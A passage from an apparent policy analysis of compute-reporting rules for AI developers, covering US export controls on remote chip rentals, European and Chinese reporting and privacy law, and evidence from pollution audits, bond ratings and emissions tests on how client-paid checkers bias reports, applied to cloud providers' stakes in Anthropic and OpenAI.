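Soon after the bureau announced the rule, chip sellers reportedly warned specialised cloud providers that they could lose access to Nvidia's advanced chips if they rented even part of their capacity to Chinese companies. Outlook India relays this from a CNBC report that cited two people familiar with the matter. Nvidia's earlier position was that it would not sell to providers renting more than half of their chips to Chinese companies. Sellers were also looking for other buyers for chips meant for data centres with Chinese customers.

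The report relies on unnamed sources, but the behaviour it describes would make commercial sense. A seller that allows no Chinese customers doesn't have to examine the data centre's checks, keep track of the number of chips or worry about linked sites, and it loses little if other buyers are waiting. Banks have behaved similarly under anti-money-laundering rules, closing the accounts of whole groups of customers instead of assessing each one.

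A ban of this kind is strong enforcement, but it may leave the regulator knowing less about what Chinese companies are doing. A company that could otherwise rent 500 chips openly and legally has a reason to hide its ownership. A data centre that would have recorded it as a lawful customer may instead turn it away or fail to recognise it as Chinese.

### Disputes over the bureau's authority

The bureau also claims that some of these rentals were already illegal. It says its 2023 rule on chips exported for a restricted company applies when that company is a data centre's main remote user, with more than 50 per cent of its computing power. If a data centre had 1,000 chips and rented 600 to a Chinese company, the original export may have needed a licence. The bureau says companies that broke this rule should report themselves. Morrison Foerster call the bureau's claims about past arrangements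 contestable, and those claims are hard to reconcile with the bureau's earlier advice on renting.

A court might also ask whether Congress gave the bureau the power to regulate remote access. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 concerns exports, and the law firm WilmerHale doubts that it clearly covers a service that a foreign data centre provides to a foreign customer. The bureau had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend the law to remote access, apparently because it believed it needed the new law.

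The House of Representatives has passed that bill, but the Senate had not by late November 2026. If the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to start again. The bureau can defend the rule as a regulation of chips, because a licence depends on the transfer or use of hardware that remains under American export law. That argument is stronger for a new shipment than for chips that have been in a foreign data centre for two years.

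### Duties in Europe and China

The European Union's AI Act does not require a cloud provider to report its customers' large training runs or to confirm the figures that developers submit.

European law requires some data centres to report information, but the aim is to save energy. Under the Energy Efficiency Directive and a 2024 regulation, operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment must report each year to a European database on matters such as their energy and water use, the capacity of their equipment, and how much waste heat they reuse. A server with eight H100s can draw about 10 kilowatts, so the duty can apply to a site with around 400 of these chips, about half the number that triggers the American export rule.

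The figures cover a whole site for a year, so they would not show which of a cloud provider's customers used the power or distinguish a 60-day training run from ten months of inference. They could be more useful for a site that served one developer. If a developer claimed to have trained a model entirely at one site, but the energy figure it must document under the AI Act exceeded the site's total for the period, at least one of these statements would be wrong. If the developer rented the site, the landlord's report would give the regulator a partly independent figure for comparison.

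The EU also requires cloud companies to report serious security incidents under NIS2, a cybersecurity directive. A break-in at a cloud provider might qualify, but a customer's undeclared training run would not.

In China, rules in force since September 2025 require app stores to ask, before listing an app, whether it generates content with AI and, if so, to check the developer's materials on how it labels that content. The government is therefore using deployment platforms to verify a disclosure, although the disclosure concerns labels and not the model's training. Network operators in China must also establish customers' real identities for many services. According to Lu, recent policy discussions suggest China may be considering measures based on compute.

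### Contracts and privacy law

Cloud providers have promised their customers considerable privacy. Lu writes that Amazon, Microsoft and Google offer encryption for stored data, let customers keep the keys, and sell confidential computing. Their policies also limit when employees may look at a customer's data. A provider without the key could not comply with an order to inspect the data unless it redesigned its service, but it could still read its own billing records.

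A legal duty to report would normally override a promise of confidentiality, but a provider that volunteered the information might break its contract. In the United States, it might also break the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which generally bars cloud companies that serve the public from giving a government agency records about a customer, even if those records leave out the contents of the customer's files and messages. The main exceptions are customer consent and legal procedures such as a subpoena. Providers that wanted to join a voluntary reporting scheme could ask for consent in their terms of service, although a vague clause might not be enough.

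European data-protection law covers information about people, which can include an employee's name, telephone number or internet address, but not the number of chip-hours a company rented. A provider may process personal data when European or national law requires it, so a new reporting duty could supply the legal basis if it were limited to what the regulator needs. Sending the regulator users' prompts would be much harder to justify, because they can contain medical records and private conversations.

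The EU's Digital Services Act also bars governments from imposing a general duty on hosting services, including cloud services, to monitor what customers store or to search for signs of illegal activity. This ban probably doesn't cover a requirement to report how many chips each customer rents, but it might cover a requirement that Hugging Face scan every file for undeclared models.

### Conflicting orders from different countries

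A developer can have its headquarters in one country and rent chips in another from a company based in a third. Each country may claim a right to the records or forbid their release.

Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, an American provider that receives a valid order must produce the data it controls, even if they are a German customer's records stored in Ireland. European data-protection law generally allows such a transfer of personal data only if the order is based on an international agreement or the provider has another lawful ground. The EU's Data Act extends some of this protection to non-personal data by requiring cloud providers to prevent foreign governments' access where it would conflict with European or national law.

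China's Data Security Law forbids organisations in the country to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. This could complicate the new export rule. A data centre in Thailand may ask a Chinese customer for ownership documents. The data centre would pass these to its chip supplier, which might have to give them to the American bureau. If the customer decided that Chinese law prevented it from answering, the missing information would count as a warning sign under section 744.24. The customer would probably lose the chips, even if it had nothing to hide.

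Governments could reduce these conflicts by agreeing on a short list of facts that providers may share, such as a customer's legal name, chip type, number of chips and rental dates. They would still have to agree on who may receive these facts and for what purpose. A Chinese company would have reason to object if a record it supplied for a safety check could also lead to it losing access to the hardware.

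### The constitutional argument in the United States

The US Constitution could limit a reporting duty even if Congress enacted one. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and Lu argues that the government may violate it by forcing a provider to hand over customers' data, particularly data that customers have encrypted.

The Fourth Amendment restricts the government, so it usually doesn't cover a search by a private company. But Lu argues that a court may treat a cloud provider as the government's agent if the provider has no independent purpose for the monitoring. A provider clearly has such a purpose for counting chip-hours, because it uses them for billing. A workload classifier would be harder to defend if the provider ran it only to find training runs that customers had not reported to the government.

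Lu also addresses the third-party doctrine, under which people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they give to a company. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine to bank records in 1976, but in 2018 declined to extend it to long-term records of a mobile phone's location, which reveal a great deal about a person's life. Lu concludes that the doctrine may leave usage figures unprotected but should not cover encrypted content. A provider that stores encrypted data cannot read it if only the customer has the key.

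The power and chip readings used to classify workloads are harder to fit into a legal category. An hourly average resembles the reading on an electricity meter. Millions of readings a second may reveal a model's design, as research cited by Gargiulo and Kulp suggests, and so come closer to its contents. In 2001 the Supreme Court held that police had searched a house when they measured its heat from the street with a thermal camera. The case shows that a measurement from outside can count as a search, though it concerned a home rather than a data centre.

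Lu's second argument relies on the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to silence it. She regards code as a form of expression, so an order to write a decryption tool would compel the provider to speak. Apple made a similar argument in 2016, when the Federal Bureau of Investigation wanted it to write software to help unlock an attacker's phone. The bureau found another way to unlock it and dropped the case before the dispute was settled. The government could answer that such an order concerns what the code does, not what it expresses, and American courts have sometimes accepted that distinction.

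She thinks the First Amendment would probably allow the government to require routine compute data, but that requests for subjective assessments would be more doubtful. The January 2024 draft might have required such an assessment, since a provider had to report models with dangerous capabilities. By the same reasoning, a regulator could more safely require a provider to report 28.8 million chip-hours than to certify that a developer's model stayed below a legal threshold, because certification requires judging which operations count.

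Supporters of customer checks agree with much of this. The comment in Issues in Science and Technology argues that providers would give the government verified information about customers, much as banks already do, without exposing what those customers store or run. Lu herself accepts reports on processing power and training time. The comment's argument is persuasive for ordinary billing records, although even these can reveal a commercial secret. A rival that learned when a developer had rented 20,000 chips could guess when the developer's next model would appear, so the regulator would have to keep the records confidential.

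The strongest current American duties are likely to face the fewest constitutional objections because they mostly concern foreigners. Section 744.24 mostly covers foreign data centres and their foreign customers. In 1990 the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not protect a foreigner's property abroad from an American search when the owner had no substantial connection to the United States. A law that required Amazon to report on Anthropic's training would concern an American customer with full constitutional protection, so lawmakers would have to draft it more narrowly.

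## How much does it distort a check when the checked party pays for it?

If a law required Amazon to report on Anthropic's training, Amazon would be checking one of its own customers. Firms in other trades have long checked the companies that pay them, and economists have measured how this affects their reports. In one Indian state, auditors hired by factories reported about 85 per cent of pollution readings as within the legal limit, but independent measurements put the figure at about 56 per cent. The effect was much smaller in a study of working conditions, where auditors reported 8 per cent fewer violations when the factory's side paid.

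### When does a truthful report pay?

If a checker reports a client's violation, the client may take its business elsewhere. If the checker hides the violation, someone may find out. A checker that cared only about money would report truthfully when:

p × V < q × L

V is the value of the client's future business, and p is how much a truthful report raises the chance of losing it. L is what the checker would lose if someone exposed a false report, which could include fines, other clients and its licence, and q is the chance of exposure.

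Suppose, with invented figures, that a client's future business is worth $5 million to the checker, that a truthful report adds 50 percentage points to the chance of losing it, and that a false report has a 5 per cent chance of being discovered, which would cost the checker L. On average, a truthful report costs the checker 0.5 × $5 million = $2.5 million, while a false one costs 0.05 × L. The truthful report is cheaper only if L is above $50 million, ten times the value of the client's business.

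If a regulator rechecked enough reports to raise q, the chance of exposure, to 20 per cent, a loss of $12.5 million would be enough. If the client could not choose its checker, p would fall to zero and almost any penalty would be enough. Heavy fines are less useful when exposure is unlikely. With q at 1 per cent, the loss would have to be $250 million, which may be more than the checker owns.

The condition is a simplification, since many people would refuse to sign a false report however much it paid. It also leaves out two rewards for dishonesty. A checker that makes up its results saves the cost of doing the work, and a reputation for leniency may attract new clients.

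### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a state in western India, ordered that factories likely to pollute heavily submit a yearly environmental audit to the state's pollution regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons and measured the pollution in the factory's waste water and chimney gases.

The scheme required auditors to renew their certificates every two years and barred audit firms from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row. A firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate. But the regulator hardly supervised the auditors and gave their reports only a cursory review, because it did not believe them. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although taking all the measurements at a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000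 rupees. Many auditors probably did not take every reading they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe an experiment that changed these incentives in 2009 and 2010. Working with the regulator, they took all 473 factories subject to this kind of audit in two industrial regions and placed about half of them, chosen at random, under a new system with four parts:

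1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
2. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool instead of a payment from the factory.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These repeat measurements are called back-checks.
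4. In the second year, an auditor's pay depended on how closely its readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other factories kept hiring and paying their own auditors. Towards the end of the second year, the researchers had the colleges take back-checks at a sample of these factories too, without warning the auditors. They could then compare each auditor's report with a second measurement of the same pollutant at the same place.

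Auditors working for the factories reported that 93 per cent of chimneys met the limit for dust, and 73 per cent of their readings were between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit. The back-checks put only 19 per cent of readings in that range and 59 per cent over the limit. If factories had been keeping their emissions just under the limit, the back-check readings would have clustered there too.

Across all the pollutants, auditors reported 84.5 per cent of readings as within the limit, compared with 55.7 per cent in the back-checks, a gap of 28.8 percentage points. Part of this gap may have arisen without false reporting by auditors, because factories knew when the auditor was coming and could have run their filters only on that day. But factories under the new system also knew the dates, and their gap was only about 5 points. False reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent under that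 system.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new system. This is good evidence that the change in incentives altered the firms' behaviour, and that the result did not come only from the new system attracting more honest auditors. Some false reporting continued, as auditors still placed 39 per cent of dust readings in the band just below the limit, while the back-checks placed 14 per cent there.

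### How the factories responded

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at factories in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, where a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary. For organic waste in water that received no further treatment, one standard deviation was 203 milligrams per litre, so a fall of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre, which is more than the legal limit of 30.

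Nearly all of the improvement came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could have been chance. This is probably because factories slightly above the limit had little to fear from an honest auditor. The regulator threatened closure or ordered a factory's power cut off in fewer than 10 per cent of cases when pollution was up to one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70 per cent when it was over ten times the limit.

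The average also depends partly on a few factories with extremely high readings. Duflo and colleagues thought these readings were genuine, but when they capped them, the estimated fall in pollution shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They tentatively estimated the reform's cost at about $1,300 per factory and its benefits at $7,300.

### Which part of the reform worked?

The experiment measured the combined effect of the new system's parts, because every factory under that system received all of them. To measure each part's effect separately, the researchers would have needed one group of factories with only random assignment, another with only back-checks, and so on, and they had too few factories for that.

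The package changed every term in the incentive condition at once. Random assignment lowered p, because a factory could no longer dismiss an auditor for an unwelcome report. Back-checks raised q. The accuracy bonus and the higher fee raised L, because an auditor excluded from the scheme would lose better-paid work. The fee also covered the cost of taking the measurements. The 80 per cent fall in false reports is consistent with back-checks having caused nearly all of it, but also with several other explanations.

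The parts may also have depended on each other. An auditor who was paid more but not back-checked could keep the extra money and go on inventing readings. If factories still chose their auditors, the threat of back-checks would have to outweigh the business that a reputation for leniency brings. If auditors were randomly assigned but paid the old price, an honest one could not afford the laboratory tests.

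The evidence about individual parts of the new system is weaker. Reported pollution under that system jumped by 0.257 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, with no similar jump at the other factories. The bonus probably made auditors more accurate, but the researchers introduced it for everyone in the new system at the same time, so another change that year could explain the jump. Auditors also reported more accurately at factories under the old system after a recent back-check, which suggests that the risk of exposure matters in itself.

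The results cover only two years, which gave the back-checkers little time to form relationships with the auditors. Duflo and colleagues warn that back-checkers and auditors might collude in the long run, which would lower q again. Each year, about 30 per cent of the factories under the new system filed no audit, a similar share to the other factories, so better incentives for auditors did not lead more factories to file one.

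### Bond ratings before and after borrowers paid

A credit rating is a grade for how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. John Moody published the first bond ratings in 1909, in a book he offered for sale, according to *The Value of Ratings* (Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt, 2024). For decades, rating agencies earned their money from investors who wanted the ratings. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds, and its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974.

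For four years, therefore, the two agencies rated many of the same bonds, but only one took money from the issuer. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, used this period to measure the effect of charging issuers. While investors still paid S&P, its ratings were lower than Moody's for the same bonds. After S&P began charging issuers, its ratings rose to the same level as Moody's. A general improvement in companies' finances could not explain why the gap closed, because it would have raised Moody's ratings too.

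In an earlier summary of the study, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011) put the average rating increase at about 20 per cent of a category, equivalent to raising one bond in five by a full category. The increase lowered the interest a company paid by about 0.1 percentage points, saving it $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars.

S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees, where it had most to gain from pleasing the issuer, or that had lower credit quality, where the issuer had most to gain from a better grade. Duflo and colleagues cite a later comparison of an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. The gap between the two agencies' ratings was also wider when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

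However, higher ratings are not necessarily less accurate. Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, found that after the agencies began charging issuers, their ratings predicted default better and earlier relative to those of agencies that investors paid. This suggests that the earlier ratings may have been too low. Bonsall emphasises that charging issuers gave the agencies contractual ties to them, and an agency with such ties may learn things about a company that outsiders do not know.

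Both findings could be true, because an agency that knows more can become better at ranking companies by risk and still give its most valuable clients slightly higher grades than they deserve. But Bonsall's result means that the increase of 20 per cent of a category doesn't measure error, since it may have been a mix of bias and correction.

### Car emissions tests and the fear of losing a customer

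In New York State, private garages test whether cars meet pollution rules. The state fixes the price of a test, so garages cannot compete on price, but they can attract drivers with a reputation for passing cars. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010 to find out whether competition made garages more lenient.

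A test cost only about $27 in the New York City area and $11 elsewhere, but V in this trade comes mostly from later repairs. The owner of a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee could expect to spend more than $2,200 a year on servicing and repairs, about half of it gross profit for the garage. Failing a test made an owner 11 per cent less likely to return the following year. If that drop is relative to the usual return rate of 42 per cent, a garage that did all of the Jeep's repairs and failed it would lose about $50 in expected profit the next year, more than the fee for the test.

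Each additional rival within 0.2 miles raised a garage's pass rate by about 0.07 percentage points. The increase is small because 93 per cent of cars passed anyway, but it amounts to passing about one in 100 of the cars that should have failed. In the incentive condition, a nearby rival raises p because an unhappy owner can go elsewhere.

The researchers couldn't assign rivals to garages at random, so they looked for signs that something other than leniency was responsible. Garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those run by police departments and electricity companies, had no outside customers to lose, and they did not become more lenient when there were more garages nearby. The effect of competition was also larger for cars made before 2001, which were easier to pass dishonestly because the rules allowed more of their self-checks to be incomplete. Competition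 increased leniency more at newly opened garages, which had few regular customers, than at established ones.

### Audits of suppliers' factories

Clothing brands and other large companies often commission audits of working conditions at their suppliers' factories. Sometimes the company pays, and sometimes the factory or its agent does. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, compared these arrangements in nearly 17,000 audits by one auditing firm, covering almost 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries.

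Auditors reported an average of 5.9 violations when the supplier or its agent paid and 6.5 when the buyer paid, a difference of about 8 per cent. The comparison controlled for lasting differences between suppliers, such as size and industry. According to interviews at the auditing firm, the buyer nearly always decided who paid, and the supplier's record of violations did not affect that decision. This makes it less likely that the difference arose because factories with good conditions paid for more of their own audits.

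However, the study has no equivalent of Gujarat's back-checks, so nobody knows how many violations the auditors missed under either arrangement. The count also treats all violations alike, so the average would hardly change if an auditor left out only violations such as locked exits and barred windows. These trapped some of the hundreds of workers killed in a 2012 fire at a factory in Pakistan, weeks after auditors had certified its working conditions.

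| Trade | What the researchers compared | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Pollution audits (Duflo and colleagues) | Readings by factory-paid auditors and independent readings | 28.8 percentage points more readings within the limit |
| Bond ratings (Jiang and colleagues) | S&P's ratings before and after it charged issuers | Ratings higher by about 20% of a category |
| Emissions tests (Bennett and colleagues) | Garages with more and fewer nearby rivals | About 1 in 100 failing cars passed for each added rival |
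| Factory audits (Short and colleagues) | Audits paid for by supplier and by buyer | 8% fewer violations reported |

These figures use different scales and do not all measure the same thing. Only the first compares a paid checker's report with an independent measurement, and the third measures the effect of competition when customers already pay. The Gujarat figure is probably large partly because auditors there could invent readings with almost no risk of discovery. The auditors in the supplier study worked for one large firm whose main customers, the brands, wanted to learn about problems, so a supplier that paid for one audit could not easily take the brands' business away from the firm.

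### Biases that remain when someone else pays

A checker can still be biased when someone other than the checked company pays, because that payer may also want a particular answer. Investors who own a company's bonds, for instance, may prefer that its rating stay high. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes preliminary evidence that investors' preferences can bias the ratings they pay for. The bias was weaker when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who could presumably better spot a doubtful rating.

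Ownership can have a similar effect. Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors, the two largest shareholders in Moody's, together held about 23.5 per cent of it between 2001 and 2010. *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2015) found that Moody's rated bonds from companies important to these two investors more favourably than S&P did. The difference was greater when their investment was larger or they had held it longer. This effect did not depend on a fee, so a rule about who pays for ratings would not have prevented it.

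Some audit errors are unrelated to who pays. In the supplier study, audits found about 4 per cent fewer violations when someone on the team had audited the same factory before, possibly because returning auditors looked for the same problems again or had grown friendly with the managers. Teams found about 0.14 more violations for each additional training course their best-trained member had taken. At that rate, four extra courses would make up for most of the 0.6 violations missed when the supplier paid.

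Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, makes a related argument that S&P's ratings of bonds backed by risky American mortgages were inaccurate between 2007 and 2009 even when S&P had no incentive to inflate them. Lucas writes as a practitioner on his own website, so his account carries less weight than the studies above, but he is right that a checker without a conflict of interest can still use a poor method.

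### Can reputation and liability keep a paid checker honest?

Defenders of client-paid checks argue that a checker's reputation is worth more than any single fee. *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness* summarises the argument as it applies to credit ratings, which is that an agency depends so heavily on investors' trust that no issuer could pay it enough to risk losing it. The incentive condition shows when this could be true. In the invented example, honesty required L to be above $50 million. A checker with 100 clients worth $5 million each would lose that much if a scandal drove away a tenth of them. A checker with only three such clients could lose at most $10 million from the other two, so fines or other penalties would have to make up the remaining $40 million.

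Evidence suggests that client-paid checks can be useful. Bonsall's finding on defaults suggests that rating agencies kept providing good information after issuers began paying. Jiang and colleagues found no rise in S&P's ratings of bonds with less at stake, so the new fees did not corrupt every rating. Auditors paid by suppliers still reported nearly six violations per audit. Even under Gujarat's old system, auditors reported about 17 per cent of readings as over the limit. Other research by Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors there who were known for accuracy could charge more, perhaps because some factories wanted a report that the regulator would believe.

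Repeat business can make a checker more or less lenient. New York garages had less reason to be lenient with customers who were unlikely to leave. For example, competition had little effect on the pass rates of luxury cars, whose owners were less inclined to switch garages. A loyal client lowers p, which reduces the expected loss from an honest report. But a long relationship also raises V, and the supplier study suggests that familiarity can make auditors less thorough.

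The case for liability is weaker in these trades because it depends on someone discovering the false report. Gujarat's law already threatened dishonest auditors with the loss of their certificates, but there was so little checking that the chance of discovery, q, was close to zero, and the size of the penalty, L, hardly mattered. New York checked more. In 2010 it carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover checks on its garages, covering each at least once, then revoked 66 licences and suspended 109, about 1.5 per cent of the garages in the study. A dishonest garage's risk of punishment was higher than that, since the total includes honest garages, but the risk from any single false pass was probably very small. Bennett and colleagues cite estimates from California, Mexico and New York that garages fraudulently passed between 20 and 50 per cent of the cars that should have failed.

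Some researchers doubt that penalties can work, because they think bias is mostly unconscious. Duflo and colleagues cite the psychologist Max Bazerman and others, who argue that auditors cannot remain impartial once they are closely involved with a client. The risk of exposure would not deter an auditor who sincerely believed a flattering report. The Gujarat results count against the strongest version of this view, since the same audit firms reported more honestly when their incentives changed. But auditors can deceive themselves much more easily when grading a company's prospects than when measuring dust in a chimney.

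The number of checkers matters too. Competition among garages encouraged leniency, and Bennett and colleagues cite research finding that bond ratings rose after a third large agency entered the market. With fewer checkers, a client has fewer places to shop for a favourable report, so p is lower. Duflo and colleagues agree that reputation should work better in a concentrated market, but they point to the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, when a few large agencies dominated the rating of American mortgage bonds and their ratings were still unreliable.

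## What conflicts of interest do cloud providers, hosts and platforms have?

A cloud provider that had to report on an AI developer would have far more money at stake than the auditors in Gujarat did. The provider sells the developer the computing power it would report on, and may own part of the developer, resell its models and compete with it. Hosts and deployment platforms have some of the same conflicts.

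### Paid for the activity it would report

A cloud provider earns its income from the training run it would be checking, whereas an auditor is paid for the audit. The sums are also much larger than audit fees. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, while large companies typically pay their financial auditors tens of millions of dollars a year.

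Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer's contract brings a provider a margin of $600 million a year, and that a truthful report of a violation adds 10 percentage points to the chance of losing it. Counting only one year's margin, the truthful report costs the provider an average of 0.10 × $600 million = $60 million. If a false report has a 5 per cent chance of discovery, honesty pays only if exposure would cost the provider more than:

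$60 million ÷ 0.05 = $1.2 billion

With five years of margin at stake, the figure would be $6 billion.

It is hard to see what would cause a loss of that size. Under the European Union's AI Act, fines for false information about a model fall on the developer, because the cloud provider has no duty to report. Damage to a cloud provider's reputation may not lose it much business either, because its other customers are shops, banks and hospitals that would never use its reports on AI developers. Some might even prefer a provider that tells governments as little as possible. Governments also rent cloud services and could leave a dishonest provider, but only after discovering the dishonesty.

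The chance of losing the customer may be smaller than in the example. Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon through April 2036. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO*, Anthropic can cancel only if Amazon materially breaches the agreement, and it must pay any shortfall in its promised spending. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* reports that Anthropic also told investors that moving its work to other providers would be "costly" and "time-consuming". An honest report by Amazon would therefore risk little of the income already under contract.

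Amazon would have more reason to worry about losing the next contract. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895.4 billion on purchases and leases from all its suppliers, nearly all of it for computing, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). A developer that buys on this scale from several suppliers can give its new orders to the one that causes it the least trouble.

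### Owning part of the customer

The three largest American cloud companies all own shares in developers that rent their computers.

| Provider and developer | Ownership | Computing the developer has agreed to buy |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | 24% in September 2026 | An additional $250 billion, agreed in October 2025 |
| Amazon and Anthropic | About 9% in October 2026, plus loans it can convert into shares | At least $110 billion through 2036 |
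| Google and Anthropic | At least 6.6% in October 2026 | At least $114.5 billion through 2033 |
| Microsoft and Anthropic | Shares bought in November 2026 | At least $44.9 billion |

The figures for OpenAI come from Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). Microsoft's share of OpenAI has been shrinking. It was about 27 per cent in March 2026, according to om.co's *What Microsoft’s 10-Q Says About OpenAI* (2026). Bloomberg calculated the percentages for Amazon and Google from Anthropic's filing, before Anthropic sold shares to the public in November. Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Microsoft were among the companies that bought shares privately in that sale.

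Cloud providers' stakes in AI companies can matter more than their computing contracts. The Tech Portal reports that Amazon's and Google's holdings in Anthropic were each worth more than $100 billion at the sale price of $83 a share. Microsoft told investors in October 2025 that it had "roughly 10Xed" its investment in OpenAI.

Suppose a truthful report would lower the value of a provider's $100 billion stake by 1 per cent on average. The provider would lose $1 billion, on top of the $60 million from the risk to its contract in the earlier example. If a false report had a 5 per cent chance of being discovered, discovery would have to cost the provider more than $21.2 billion for honesty to be the more profitable choice. The developer's shares would probably fall if the false report were discovered, but even a 10 per cent fall would cost the provider only $10 billion, less than half of that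 amount.

A part-owner does have one reason to look for problems early, because its shares might lose far more than 1 per cent of their value if the developer's model caused a disaster. However, it could raise any problem privately with the developer and never tell the regulator.

Amazon's Anthropic shares carry no votes, and Amazon has no seat or observer on the board, according to NDTV Profit. This limits Amazon's power over Anthropic's decisions, but Amazon would lose as much from a fall in the share price as it would with voting shares.

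The cloud companies are also lenders and funders. OpenAI owed Microsoft $7.2 billion for earlier transactions at the end of September 2026, and a report that badly damaged OpenAI could make that money harder to collect. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). Amazon has promised Anthropic up to $15 billion in stages, each conditional on Anthropic reaching a set amount of computing capacity. Amazon presumably confirms the capacity before it pays, which suggests that a provider can check a developer's compute carefully when its own money depends on it.

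### Influence without control

Competition authorities in the United States and Britain have examined whether these partnerships harm competition. Their findings are also relevant to whether a cloud provider can report honestly on its partner.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) began looking into Microsoft and OpenAI in December 2023. The previous month, OpenAI's board had dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, without telling Microsoft first, then reappointed him four days later. The CMA thought Microsoft might have helped to bring him back and gained control of OpenAI's commercial policy. According to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), Microsoft had a "high level of material influence" over that policy but did not control it, so the CMA had no power to review the partnership as a merger. The CMA added that this did not mean the partnership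 raised no competition concerns.

It takes much stronger ties between companies to trigger merger law than to break the rules on auditors' independence. American rules forbid a financial auditor to directly own any shares in a company it audits. Under the British decision, Microsoft did not control OpenAI, but it was OpenAI's largest investor, and the two companies' senior managers were in regular contact.

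In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and of Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The staff used legal powers to obtain private documents. The deals gave the cloud companies shares in the developers, certain rights to their revenue, and some rights to be consulted or to exercise control. The developers received large amounts of discounted computing and promised to spend billions of dollars on their partners' clouds. More than one partnership restricted the developer's dealings with other cloud companies.

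Such restrictions help a regulator in one way, because a provider with exclusive rights has more complete records. But the provider with the most complete records of a developer's computing is also likely to be the one that an honest report would hurt most. Until January 2025, Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive supplier of computing, apart from any exceptions it allowed, and could have come close to vouching for the total amount OpenAI used. OpenAI has since been able to use more providers. Microsoft's conflict of interest may shrink as a result, but its bills also cover a smaller share of OpenAI's training.

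The partnerships also differ. Microsoft has access to OpenAI's intellectual property until 2032 and can build OpenAI's models into its own products, according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Where Dependence Sits* (2026), while Anthropic has given Amazon no comparable rights. The law firm saw Amazon mainly as a supplier of infrastructure and a distributor.

A cloud company that sells an AI company's models bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes on the rest. Hindustan Times reports that sales through Amazon, Google and Microsoft produced 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 per cent in 2023. Anthropic's fees to such sales partners rose by $2.7 billion from a year earlier. A cloud company that reported a missing safeguard in Claude, Anthropic's family of models, could therefore lose both its fee and income from computing, though the loss might be modest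 if the customer switched to another model in the same catalogue.

### Depending on one customer

Microsoft received $10 billion in revenue from OpenAI in the quarter that ended on 30 September 2026, about 11 per cent of its total revenue. This was more than it earned from any one of Xbox, search and advertising, or Windows licences and Surface devices (Bishop, 2026, *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*). The $10 billion combines OpenAI's payments for cloud services with a share of OpenAI's revenue, and Microsoft did not say how much came from each.

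Microsoft's future sales depended on OpenAI even more heavily. In early 2026, OpenAI accounted for 45 per cent of Microsoft's contracted but undelivered business, according to StatementDog's earnings call transcript, *微軟 (MSFT) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*. When asked about this, Microsoft's managers said the other 55 per cent came from many industries and regions and had grown by 28 per cent in a year.

Some of this revenue began as the provider's own money. In an opinion article, *What Regulators Should Do About The AI Industry's Hidden Financial Loop*, Lee (2026) says that Microsoft reportedly made a significant part of its investment in OpenAI as Azure cloud credits. OpenAI spent the credits on training, and Microsoft recorded their use as revenue. Lee argues that this revenue supported Microsoft's share price, which in turn justified more investment. If so, a report that led OpenAI to train less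 could cost Microsoft more than its margin on the contract.

Lee wants cloud companies to publish the share of their cloud revenue that comes from companies they partly own. A regulator could use the figure to estimate how much a provider would lose by reporting truthfully. Microsoft has since published its total revenue from OpenAI, which partly meets Lee's proposal.

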